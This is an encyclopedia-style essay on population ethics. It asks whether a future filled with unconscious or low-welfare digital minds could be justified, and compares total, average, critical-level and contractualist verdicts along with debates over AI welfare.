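# Whether a future dominated by low-welfare or unconscious minds can be justified

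## The kind of future in question and the two verdicts on it

Most of the resources a civilisation can ever reach might one day go to minds that feel nothing, or little worth having, while a small share gives people alive today very long and happy lives. Whether anyone could justify such a future is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. The answer also depends partly on whose consent such an arrangement needs.

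Carl Shulman raised the question in a 2012 essay on arguments against utilitarianism. He described three kinds of future: one populated mostly by unconscious creatures, one whose creatures are far less happy than their resources would allow, and one in which most resources are wasted on fruitless competition. He measured happiness against hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. He wrote that all three futures do terribly by utilitarian measures compared with what was possible. In a single sentence, he said that a contractualist might find them acceptable, as long as present humans got a small share of the resources to live for a billion years. He added at the end of the essay that he remained sympathetic to the utilitarian side in many of the disputes he had described.

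Both verdicts depend on the idea of welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A life at the zero level is neither good nor bad for its subject, a life above it is worth having, and a life below it is bad for its subject. A total utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in each outcome and ranks the outcome with the larger total as better. On the usual assumption that nothing can be good or bad for a thing without experience, an unconscious machine adds zero to the total, however intelligent it is.

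For a total utilitarian, the total welfare in such a future matters less than how far it falls short of the best total available. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons why that shortfall could be enormous. Boredom and tolerance dull human pleasures, which evolution shaped to serve reproduction rather than happiness. An engineered mind need not have the same limits. It could run on hardware fast enough to fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, and it would probably cost much less to sustain than a human body. In the paper's example, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. That is a ratio of 120 to 1 in time lived, without counting any difference in happiness. A total utilitarian would therefore regard a galaxy full of unfeeling machinery as a very large loss, even if nobody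 in it suffers.

Contractualists, in the broad sense, hold that an arrangement is justified if those it must be justified to would agree to it, or could not reasonably reject it. The best-known modern version is T. M. Scanlon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that Scanlon counts an act as wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and many people's small complaints cannot outweigh one person's large complaint. Contractarians, a branch of the family that goes back to Hobbes, derive morality from bargains that self-interested agents would find worth making. Shulman used the words loosely and mainly meant the contractarian branch.

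On any of these versions, the verdict depends on whether anyone with standing has a good enough reason to object, not on the size of the total itself. A person with a billion good years ahead may have little to gain from a billion more. Each of the reply's premises (who has standing, how fast extra years lose their value, whether the small share is safe) is open to challenge.

### How competition could produce such a future

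A future of this kind could come about without anyone wanting it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how it could emerge from ordinary competition once minds can run on computers. He uses this scenario to challenge the assumption that evolution, biological or technological, will keep producing valuable things because it has done so until now. He says explicitly that the scenario is not a prediction.

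The mechanism is the one that Thomas Malthus described for human populations. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for the last two centuries, which Bostrom attributes to people wanting fewer children than they could support and to the long time it takes to produce and raise a child. Neither limit need apply to uploads, which are minds made by scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as software. A copy of an upload is an adult from its first moment. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads could double in days or less, and even at one doubling a week it would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. Resources could not keep up even if the civilisation settled other star systems, because spreading in every direction at the speed of light increases resources only as a power of the time elapsed, while unrestricted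 copying increases the population exponentially.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses the economist Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, gives a simple illustration of how copying workers would affect wages. A company with a thousand openings for programmers could find one who is very good and works very hard, and copy her a thousand times. Since anyone can add workers at the price of the hardware they run on, pay drops towards that price. Shulman and Bostrom call this level of pay machine subsistence and point out that it may be too little for a human being to live on. A guaranteed income would not help for long if copying stayed unrestricted, because the number of claimants would grow beyond what any budget could cover.

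Even at subsistence, though, Hanson's emulated people, or "ems", never go hungry or fall ill, and a virtual penthouse costs them next to nothing. They may, however, lack time off. We therefore can't judge from their poverty alone how good or bad their lives would be. Bostrom's two scenarios are different guesses about what sort of mind would do best under these conditions.

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate single abilities from uploaded minds and connect them to abilities taken from others. An upload first rents a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that runs its personal affairs. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a vast and intricate economy with no conscious minds, which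 Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". He compares its larger structures to corporations and states, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of their members. He doesn't object to the loss of biological bodies, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much as one made of neurons. He also grants that the most efficient unit might turn out to be roughly a whole human mind, if, for example, a mathematics module works well only with the language module built to fit it, but he finds no strong reason to count on that.

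In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, minds remain conscious but spend their lives on dull, repetitive labour, because humour, friendship, sport, music and other things people do for their own sake no longer help anyone to multiply. Bostrom claims that this world would have very little of what gives life its value, though he does not claim that the workers would be better off dead.

He then asks what it would mean for such minds to outcompete "eudaemonic agents", his term for those that keep both consciousness and a taste for living. It could mean that the eudaemonic agents lose what they own and die out, or that they survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Shulman's contractualist can speak only for the survivors, so the second case is the one that matters for the reply.

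Bostrom considered that case and called it a disaster too. He doubted that the survivors could keep their property, and he objected that their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better purposes. He and the contractualist can agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. But he also noted that eudaemonic agents could own a shrinking fraction of all resources without owning less. Property-owning robots without feelings could increase total resources so much that the eudaemonic agents end up richer than they would have been alone.

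### The dispute over what competition would remove

The best-known exchange on how far competition would strip minds down is between Alexander and Hanson. Alexander thinks it would strip them almost completely, because employers and workers could edit minds as well as copy them. Hanson allows in his book that ems might suppress their sexuality to work better. Alexander adds stimulants that target chosen brain regions without bodily side effects, and then direct control of the brain's reward centres, possibly by the employer. Together, he thinks, these changes would produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their task. He sees a further stage, which he associates with the writer Nick Land, in which firms run by algorithms make goods for other firms run by algorithms, with no people left as producers or consumers.

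Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful ordinary human mental traits are. Those traits exist because they once helped people compete, so a competitive economy would do better to repair and repurpose them than to replace them. For example, workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and love and sex help hold working relationships together. He also thinks Alexander undervalues work. Many of the most admired people are workaholics, including Alexander, and Hanson cannot see why a copy with the same habits would have a worthless life.

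Hanson and Alexander disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hanson confines his claim to the early em era and says explicitly that he offers no assurances about the long run, while Alexander worries mostly about where the process ends. A reader's comment under Hanson's post explains why the end might differ from the beginning. If an edited em did the same job with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry, and whoever made the edit would have good reason to look for the next one. Bostrom had already considered another reason for hope, that play and display might survive because they advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. He was sceptical because much display in nature serves sexual reproduction, which uploads do not need, and because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would use fewer resources than a display such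 as song.

Time might also favour minds that care about enjoyment. Such a mind can compete as hard as its rivals while there are still resources to claim, and start enjoying them once none are left. Until then, it only has to keep a small instruction about what to do afterwards. This works only if its values survive the wait and it does not have to spend everything on defence once the competition is over.

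Alexander writes that he is not sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they do nothing interesting with their consciousness. This leaves a gap in his argument that bears directly on the moral question, because a narrow or tedious inner life is still an inner life, and on his own premises it could be pleasant or miserable. If a generous employer controlled an em's reward centre, the em might feel wonderful, and Alexander himself calls a world with a lot of this a "lite version" of one converted to hedonium. Under a different employer, the em might be wretched. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, lists some factors that would affect the welfare of copied workers: whether employers pick people who love their jobs, whether happiness makes anyone more productive, and how much of today's unhappiness comes from things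 like injury that software does not suffer. The notes also quote Hanson's advice to study such lives closely, from the point of view of those living them, before rejecting them.

### Four cases

The same economic process could thus fill the future with very different minds, and we cannot assume that a verdict on one kind applies to the others. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the best possible use of all resources would yield 100 units of welfare. Suppose also, generously, that present humans get as much welfare as anyone could from a reserved 1 per cent of those resources, and so contribute 1 unit.

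| What fills the other 99 per cent | Welfare it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious minds | 0 | 1 |
| Minds whose lives are slightly good (1 per cent of the best yield) | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Minds whose lives are net-negative (5 per cent of the best yield, but below zero) | −4.95 | −3.95 |
| Minds whose lives are good but far below what was possible (20 per cent of the best yield) | 19.8 | 20.8 |

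The Mindless Outsourcers belong in the top row, as do resources wasted in fruitless competition, unless the competitors suffer. All-Work-And-No-Fun could fall in either of the two middle rows, depending on whether its workers' welfare is just above zero or below it. If it is below zero, a total utilitarian would prefer that the resources had gone unused. Hanson's contented workaholics fit the bottom row, where the only complaint is that things could have been about five times better, and a great many minds may be glad to exist.

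Present humans have the same lives in all four rows. If only their agreement counts, and they care only about their own lives, they have no more reason to object to the net-negative future than to the others.

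## How utilitarian theories rank such futures

A total utilitarian can calculate a future's value from three numbers: the amount of resources, the number of minds each unit of resources supports, and those minds' average welfare.

Total welfare = resources × minds per unit of resources × average welfare

Only minds with experiences count, on the usual assumption that all other minds have zero welfare. A future's value is the product of several numbers, so it can be almost nothing if one of them is close to zero, even when the others are enormous.

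All the figures in this example are invented. A civilisation has 10,000 units of resources, and its minds are counted in billions. A welfare level of 10 stands for a very happy human life, and 0.01 for a life only just worth living.

| Future | Minds per unit (billions) | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 100 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Humans only | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
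| Crowded | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Crowded and unhappy | 10,000 | −0.01 | −1,000,000 |
| Unconscious | 0 | none | 0 |
| Unconscious, plus one unit for humans | 1, on that unit only | 10 | 10 |

The crowded future scores a million points, compared with zero for extinction. That is ten times the score of a future with only humans, but only 10 per cent of the score of the best feasible future. Two total utilitarians could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still describe the crowded future in opposite terms, because one compares it with extinction and the other with the best feasible future.

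The bottom row is closest to the future that Shulman thought a contractualist might accept. It scores 10 points more than extinction and reaches one millionth of the best total. Giving the humans longer lives raises the score only if longer lives produce more welfare per unit of resources, because on the total view a billion good years in one life are worth the same as a billion equally good years spread over many lives.

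### Why the best total could be so high

The best feasible future in the table beats the human one only because it contains more minds, but the gap could be much wider. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he had no such difficulty imagining millions of times as many lives.

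Digital minds might be more numerous than human minds and also feel more. They are easy to copy and need few resources to run, so a given stock of resources supports more of them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer would not face this pressure, and could perhaps build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains.

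Speed adds less to total welfare than it may seem to, because a faster mind also needs more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human range. If so, the same hardware could run two minds at half the speed and produce the same total amount of experience. Speed matters more to someone who already exists, because it lets them turn wealth into extra years of experience.

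*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012) introduced the terms hedonium, for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, for hardware that produces as much pain as possible. Shulman argues that if a civilisation that had settled the galaxy spent more than a trivial share of its resources on either, all human and animal life would contribute negligibly to total welfare, and even computers built for other purposes would matter orders of magnitude less. By the table's figures, if the best feasible future is one of hedonium, turning 1 per cent of all resources into it would produce as much welfare as the entire humans-only future. A hedonistic utilitarian might therefore care less about whether ordinary machines feel anything than about how that 1 per cent is used.

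In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by leaving resources unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it then loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even with no digital minds and only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second. Bostrom called this astronomical waste. The argument assumes that the lives would be worth living and that each would count in full however many others there were, which many non-utilitarians also believe.

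He concluded that utilitarians should give reducing the risk of permanent failure priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of their potential value, while a permanent failure loses all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A future locked into unconscious machinery would be such a failure, because a star's energy produces no welfare whether it powers that machinery or radiates into empty space. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay to make that future less likely.

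### How much a merely acceptable future loses

A future can fall far short of the best total without being bleak. MacAskill (2025) tries to measure this gap in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse. His scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He sets the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. A future is worth 0.3, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Anything above 0.5 counts as "mostly great".

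MacAskill and Moorhouse's main test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably call this a triumph. MacAskill and Moorhouse give it an illustrative score of 0.0001 on a view that puts no upper limit on value, which means that a 1 in 10,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as having the utopia for certain. Much of the gap is due to the size of the reachable universe. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

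Applied to the future in the bottom row of the table, the same test would require a total utilitarian to judge that guaranteeing present humans their long, happy lives is no better than a one-in-a-million chance of the best feasible future, with everyone dead otherwise. That judgment is hard to accept, even though, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, someone can judge a gamble to be better and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it risks other people's lives.

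They also argue that a future can lose most of its possible value in many ways besides being too small. Suppose that a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, five of six factors score at least 0.87 and the sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. A future of unconscious minds is an extreme case, because it can score very highly on resources, intelligence and stability and still have no value.

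Theories that put an upper limit on value can rate such futures higher. If a happy solar system already comes close to that limit, the common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8. Shulman's future might also do well, because the resources that went to unfeeling machinery could not have added much. This is about as close as a theory that adds up welfare can come to the contractualist's verdict.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such theories hold up. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, anything that ours adds is a tiny step along a very long curve. Tiny steps along a curve are nearly straight, so in practice value grows in proportion to resources again. The limit could instead apply only to the difference that our own civilisation makes, but then one has to say how good and bad things combine:

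- If good and bad things each have their own limit, very little misery is enough to spoil a future. Suppose that a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. That is about one star system's worth, and on a view that treats good and bad alike it already stops the future from being mostly great.
- If one first subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit, a million galaxies of misery can cancel out against enough happiness elsewhere. Adding a single happy solar system would then lift the whole future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

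Both results are hard to believe, but the problem may lie with these particular formulas. Many people feel that a very good future for everyone alive comes close to being good enough, and a better formula might capture that. In a *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the two writers also warns against taking a tiny fraction to mean that a future is barren or hollow. Our own world might also score a tiny fraction, even with all its harm and pain removed. The fraction measures how close a future comes to the best feasible one, and the people in the common-sense utopia are wonderfully happy however small it is.

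### Averages and critical levels

Unlike the total view, the average view ranks futures by the average welfare of everyone in them. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before adding up, so a life must be more than barely worth living to count in a future's favour. The next table rescores the same futures on these two views, with a critical level of 0.05, and adds a future in which the minds around the humans are conscious and barely happy.

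| Future | Total | Average | Total above critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 10,000,000 | 10 | 9,950,000 |
| Humans only | 100,000 | 10 | 99,500 |
| Crowded | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | −4,000,000 |
| Crowded and unhappy | −1,000,000 | −0.01 | −6,000,000 |
| Unconscious | 0 | none | 0 |
| Unconscious, plus one unit for humans | 10 | 10 | 9.95 |
| Barely happy, plus one unit for humans | 999,910 | about 0.01 | about −3,999,590 |

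On the average view, a future with a billion happy humans surrounded by unconscious machinery is as good as the best feasible future, which has a million times as many people. The machinery doesn't affect the average because it has no welfare. If the machines were conscious and faintly content, the average would fall from 10 to about 0.01, even though the humans would be no worse off and every machine would have a life worth living.

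The average view supports Shulman's future only if the machines feel nothing. Someone running an economy by this view would have a reason to remove any mild pleasure its workers felt, which seems backwards. The view has other well-known problems. If the humans' welfare rose from 10 to 10.1, their future would rank above the best feasible one. In a world where everyone's life was terrible, at −10, adding people at −9 would count as an improvement.

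The critical-level view still ranks the best feasible future first, but it ranks the crowded one far below extinction. Each mind in the crowded future falls only 0.04 short of the critical level, but the shortfalls add up across 100 million billion minds. The ranking depends heavily on where the level is set, and nobody has a good way to choose it. With these figures, any level above about 0.009 puts the crowded future behind the humans-only one, and any level above 0.01 makes it worse than extinction.

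The level also applies to each life as a whole, so a pleasant but very short life might fall below it and make the world worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push towards such lives, because an employer can delete an obsolete mind and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware.

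The critical-level view has another implication that troubles even its supporters. A future with a tenth as many minds as the crowded one, each with a net-negative welfare of −0.01, scores −600,000 on this view. The crowded future, where every life is good, scores −4,000,000. The view therefore implies that the smaller population is preferable even though its members' lives are bad for them, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

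### The Repugnant Conclusion

People put up with these problems because the total view has a notorious one of its own, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. *More Lives Better Than Good Lives* (2026) states that, for any population in which everyone has a very high quality of life, a large enough population in which all lives are barely worth living would be ethically better. In the table, the crowded future already beats the humans-only one. It would also beat the best feasible future if it had more than 100,000 billion minds per unit instead of 10,000 billion.

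Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because a short series of plausible steps also leads to it. The first step starts with one billion people at welfare 10 and adds 999 billion others at welfare 1, without affecting the first billion. This does not seem to make things worse, since nobody loses and all the new lives are good. The second step evens out everyone's welfare and raises the total slightly, so that all 1,000 billion people are at 1.1. This looks like an improvement, since there is more welfare and no inequality. Repeating both steps with larger populations can bring the welfare level as close to zero as one likes.

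One has to reject a step in the argument to avoid its conclusion. Proponents of the average and critical-level views reject the step that adds people with low but positive welfare, and the problems with those views follow from that. One could instead deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, so that the final population could be worse than the first even though no step made things worse. But then a set of three or more futures might have no best member, and the theory could not be used to choose among them. One could also hold that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, but then a universe full of wonderful lives is no better than an empty one.

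Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views, in which each extra life adds less value as the population grows. They behave like the total view for small populations and more like the average view for large ones, so they share some of the average view's problems when applied to futures this large. Yew-Kwang Ng, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that every way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means giving up at least one other principle that seems very plausible. Critics who reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore have to say which principle they would give up instead.

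MacAskill's draft paper *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) rejects the idea that only welfare levels matter. It argues that nearly every existing theory recommends filling the universe with copies of one very efficient mind. Most theories say that a varied world of excellent lives would be better if everyone were raised to the level of its happiest member. If only welfare levels matter, the improved world is exactly as good as one made up of identical copies of that member, so the world of copies is better than the original varied one. MacAskill finds this hard to believe. He suggests that an experience adds less value the more very similar experiences already exist, and that there is a limit to how much any one group of similar experiences can contribute. He also assumes that barely happy experiences can together contribute only a limited amount, so no number of them can outweigh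 a rich enough variety of excellent ones.

MacAskill openly says he chose that assumption partly because it gives the result he wants. In an economy of copied workers, the view implies that the trillionth copy of a contented programmer adds almost no value. Because he treats good and bad experiences alike by default, it would also imply that the trillionth copy of a miserable programmer makes the world hardly any worse. He admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, which is a serious weakness when judging the futures discussed here.

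Parfit's comparison also allows populations of any size, whereas a real civilisation has a fixed stock of resources. A total utilitarian should therefore create whichever minds produce the most welfare per unit of resources. In the first table, the best feasible minds produce 1,000 per unit, the crowded ones 100 and humans 10, so a total utilitarian would not choose the crowded future. Whether reality is like the table depends on how welfare varies with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the largest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. They think it would be a slightly suspicious coincidence if minds of human size turned out to be best.

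### How modest the lives would be

The word "repugnant" seems to fit because people imagine lives barely worth living as grim. Hanson thinks the lives of ems near subsistence would be better than they sound. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that human wages were near subsistence for most of history and that most animals have lived the same way. In *Age of Em* he adds that nearly all ems would be poor, so poverty would not carry the low status it does in a rich society. Ems could also count on excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement once they were no longer competitive.

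Hanson's comparison with history makes these lives harder to dismiss. If a medieval farmer's life was worth living despite hunger, disease and the deaths of children, it is hard to see why a poor em's life would not be. But the comparison can't show that either life is worth living. A great many lives in the past may have been bad for the people who lived them.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2016, wrote that a middle-class parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would not feel better on hearing that nearly every animal had also lived at subsistence. He also asked why the owners of ems would not use hunger, pain and the threat of death to make them work harder. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that pain motivates workers there poorly. Caplan replied that modern employers avoid it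 because their workers can quit. Where workers could not quit, as under Stalin and the Nazis, their masters used pain freely, and Stalin's nuclear scientists worked well under the threat of execution.

Caplan has the stronger argument on the evidence from free workers. But he also predicts that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and there would be little reason to torture people like that. The total depends heavily on which of these forces is stronger. If the average welfare in the crowded future were 0.1 instead of 0.01, that future would equal the best feasible future in the table, and the critical-level view would rate it at plus 5,000,000. At −0.01, it would be a disaster on every view considered so far. These outcomes fall within a range of 0.11 on a scale where a very happy human life scores 10, and nobody can predict the welfare of an unfamiliar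 mind that precisely.

### Giving suffering more weight

Average welfare also doesn't show what a mind experiences. A mind with a welfare of 0.01 might have only an hour of faint pleasure, or it might have intense pleasures that narrowly outweigh intense pains. The total view values the two equally. MacAskill's draft describes an extreme version of this, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the total view ranks a billion galaxies of bliss below a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering combined with enough lives barely worth living.

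Suffering-focused views give more weight to bad experiences than to good ones. MacAskill, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, gives bad things between 4 and 10 times as much weight. Suppose that each mind in the crowded future has 0.03 units of good experience and 0.02 of bad. With equal weights, each life is worth 0.01 and the future's total is 1 million. If the bad counts four times as much, each life is worth −0.05 and the total is −5 million. Any weight above 1.5 makes the total negative. The best feasible future is much less sensitive to the weighting. If its inhabitants each have 10.1 units of good experience and 0.1 of bad, counting the bad ten times as much lowers the value of each life only from 10 to 9.1.

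There is also a factual dispute about whether the best pleasures can match the worst pains. Shulman assumes by default that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. He argues that both seem to place similar demands on memory, attention and decision-making, and that the evolutionary reasons for intense pain don't apply to engineered minds. Gwern, commenting on his post, replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause severe pain, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that these facts describe how evolved bodies detect damage, and that artificial minds need not work the same way. Knutsson (2017) accepts that someone could create beings with pleasures and pains beyond the human range, but questions Shulman's claim that the two are symmetrical.

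The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if we are moved mainly by the wish to get rid of unmet needs, there may be no pleasures beyond complete contentment. Some readings of Epicurus similarly treat the absence of pain as the upper limit of pleasure. On such a view, hedonium would be no better than an empty universe or a future of unconscious minds. This view is hard to reconcile with the fact that people don't usually describe their happiest moments as mere relief.

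Competition might leave little hedonium or dolorium. Another commenter on Shulman's post, Hedonic Treader, argued that natural selection among rival groups would favour those that put their resources into spreading, and so would produce little hedonium. The main use for dolorium would be extortion. Groups that cared deeply about pleasure and pain would be obvious targets, because a rival could demand their resources by threatening to create huge amounts of suffering. The threat would not work on groups that did not care.

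Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. They would give the unconscious future a score of zero, the best possible, which ranks it level with extinction and above any future in which anyone suffers. Adding present humans would make it worse unless their long lives were free of pain. Shulman's contractualist could also accept a future dominated by unconscious minds, but because humans keep a small share of it. The negative utilitarian would have reason to regret only that share, since it is the only part that could contain suffering.

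## Whether unconscious minds could have value of their own

Every theory in the last section that adds up welfare gave unconscious minds a score of zero. That score depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Only conscious beings have welfare.
2. Only beings with welfare matter for their own sake.
3. Nothing else in a world of unconscious minds has final value, which is the value a thing has as an end and not as a means to something else.

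If all three are true, a world of unconscious minds is worthless, however intelligent they are and however much they produce.

Bostrom defends something close to this argument when he describes his uninhabited society. He begins with judgments that most people make. We do not think we wrong a company by closing it when it no longer does anyone any good. We delete computer code without a qualm, and a surgeon who cuts out the part of a brain where seizures start does not wrong that part. Bostrom thinks most of us would treat an alien mechanism as complex as a human brain the same way, unless we thought it could have experiences. Since he does not mind the loss of biological bodies, the catastrophe for him is only that nobody is there to benefit from the society's enormous wealth.

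Philosophers have rejected each of the premises, but rejecting one shows only that the score might not be zero, not how far above zero it could be.

### Welfare without experience

Hedonists, who hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, can defend premise 1 most easily. But most philosophers of welfare reject hedonism. One reason is Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked while their plans for the real world came to nothing. Many people judge that life in the machine would be worse than life outside it, even if it felt better. Desire-satisfaction theorists explain this by holding that a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists instead name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, that improve a life whether or not they are enjoyed. Neither kind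 of theory has to define welfare in terms of experience.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue on this basis that some AI systems already have welfare, and would have it even if they felt nothing. Their main example is the language agent, a program that uses a large language model and records its observations, goals and plans in files, in ordinary sentences. In Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. On most philosophical accounts, a state that combines with an agent's beliefs to guide its behaviour in this way is a desire, even if the agent feels nothing. If the party succeeded, the agent got what it wanted, and on a simple desire theory its life went better. An objective-list theorist could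 say something similar about Voyager, an agent that learned to make increasingly complex items in Minecraft and stored each new skill in a library.

If they are right, Bostrom's uninhabited society is full of inhabitants, because its modules have goals and usually achieve them.

Defenders of an experience requirement can reply that every welfare good involves experience, or that a being must be conscious before anything can be good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attack the second claim by imagining a duplicate of a human being that behaves normally but feels nothing. Suppose it acquires a single, constant experience of a plain white visual field. It is now conscious, but it is hard to believe that its achievements have suddenly begun to benefit it. They also point out that someone's desires can come true while she is in a dreamless sleep, so that she can truly say on waking that her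 life improved overnight. The philosopher Andrew Lee accounts for the sleeper by requiring only the capacity for consciousness. But then a being could have welfare without ever having an experience, which makes the requirement much less appealing.

The white field is less damaging than it looks, because it has nothing to do with what the duplicate wants. Anyone who thinks a desire counts only if its owner feels drawn to the thing desired would also expect the field to make no difference. The philosopher Eden Lin proposes that the kinds of desire and knowledge that matter for welfare involve consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this proposal ad hoc. The experience machine doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only that two conscious people with equally pleasant experiences can differ in welfare. But a question Lin himself raises remains. If something other than experience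 can make one conscious being better off than another, why couldn't it do the same for unconscious beings?

Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026) that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have not shown that welfare is possible without consciousness, and that their view has stranger implications than the one they attack. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* challenges them using the theories of welfare they rely on, arguing that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories do not imply that any current AI system has welfare.

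Some philosophers think that a company can literally have beliefs and goals. If they are right, and having goals is enough for welfare, then Microsoft has welfare, which seems strange. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this implication by comparing companies to puppets. A puppet moves as it does because of what the puppeteer thinks about its movements, and Microsoft sues Google only because some lawyer has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a thing has desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This condition would exclude a large colony of modules whose members keep track of what the colony does, but the members could still have desires of their own.

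### Desires that are too easy to satisfy

Desire theories face a more serious problem when desires can be designed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want a particular red button to be pressed at least once. The stars already exist, and a single press would satisfy every mind that ever wants one. If satisfying desires is enough to make a life go well, a civilisation could produce immense welfare by filling its computers with such minds, even if none of them felt anything. An unconscious future could then have more than zero welfare, but so could almost any warehouse of computers running the right short program. A theory that ranks such a warehouse above a world of happy people is mistaken.

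We can't easily discount the button minds' desires as weak, because standard utility theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. It offers no ready-made scale for comparing a program's wish about a button with a mother's wish to see her children. Some theorists propose giving every agent's preferences equal weight, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person.

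Most desire theorists respond by restricting which desires count. Some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others require that the agent wants to have the desire, or that the desire comes with signs of emotion such as joy or stress. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could meet most of these requirements. A virtual world could use few resources to provide close equivalents of love, knowledge and achievement to minds that wanted those things and approved of wanting them. The restrictions may therefore exclude the red button but still count many other desires that take few resources to satisfy.

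The most important restriction for unconscious minds comes from L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood's distinction between two senses of wanting. People want whatever they are motivated to bring about in the behavioural sense, but only what appeals to them in the attitudinal sense. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness gets what she wants in the behavioural sense, but she has still given something up. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) concludes that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the desire involves a positive emotion or something like one. On this view, satisfying the button minds' desires would benefit them only if the button appeals to them.

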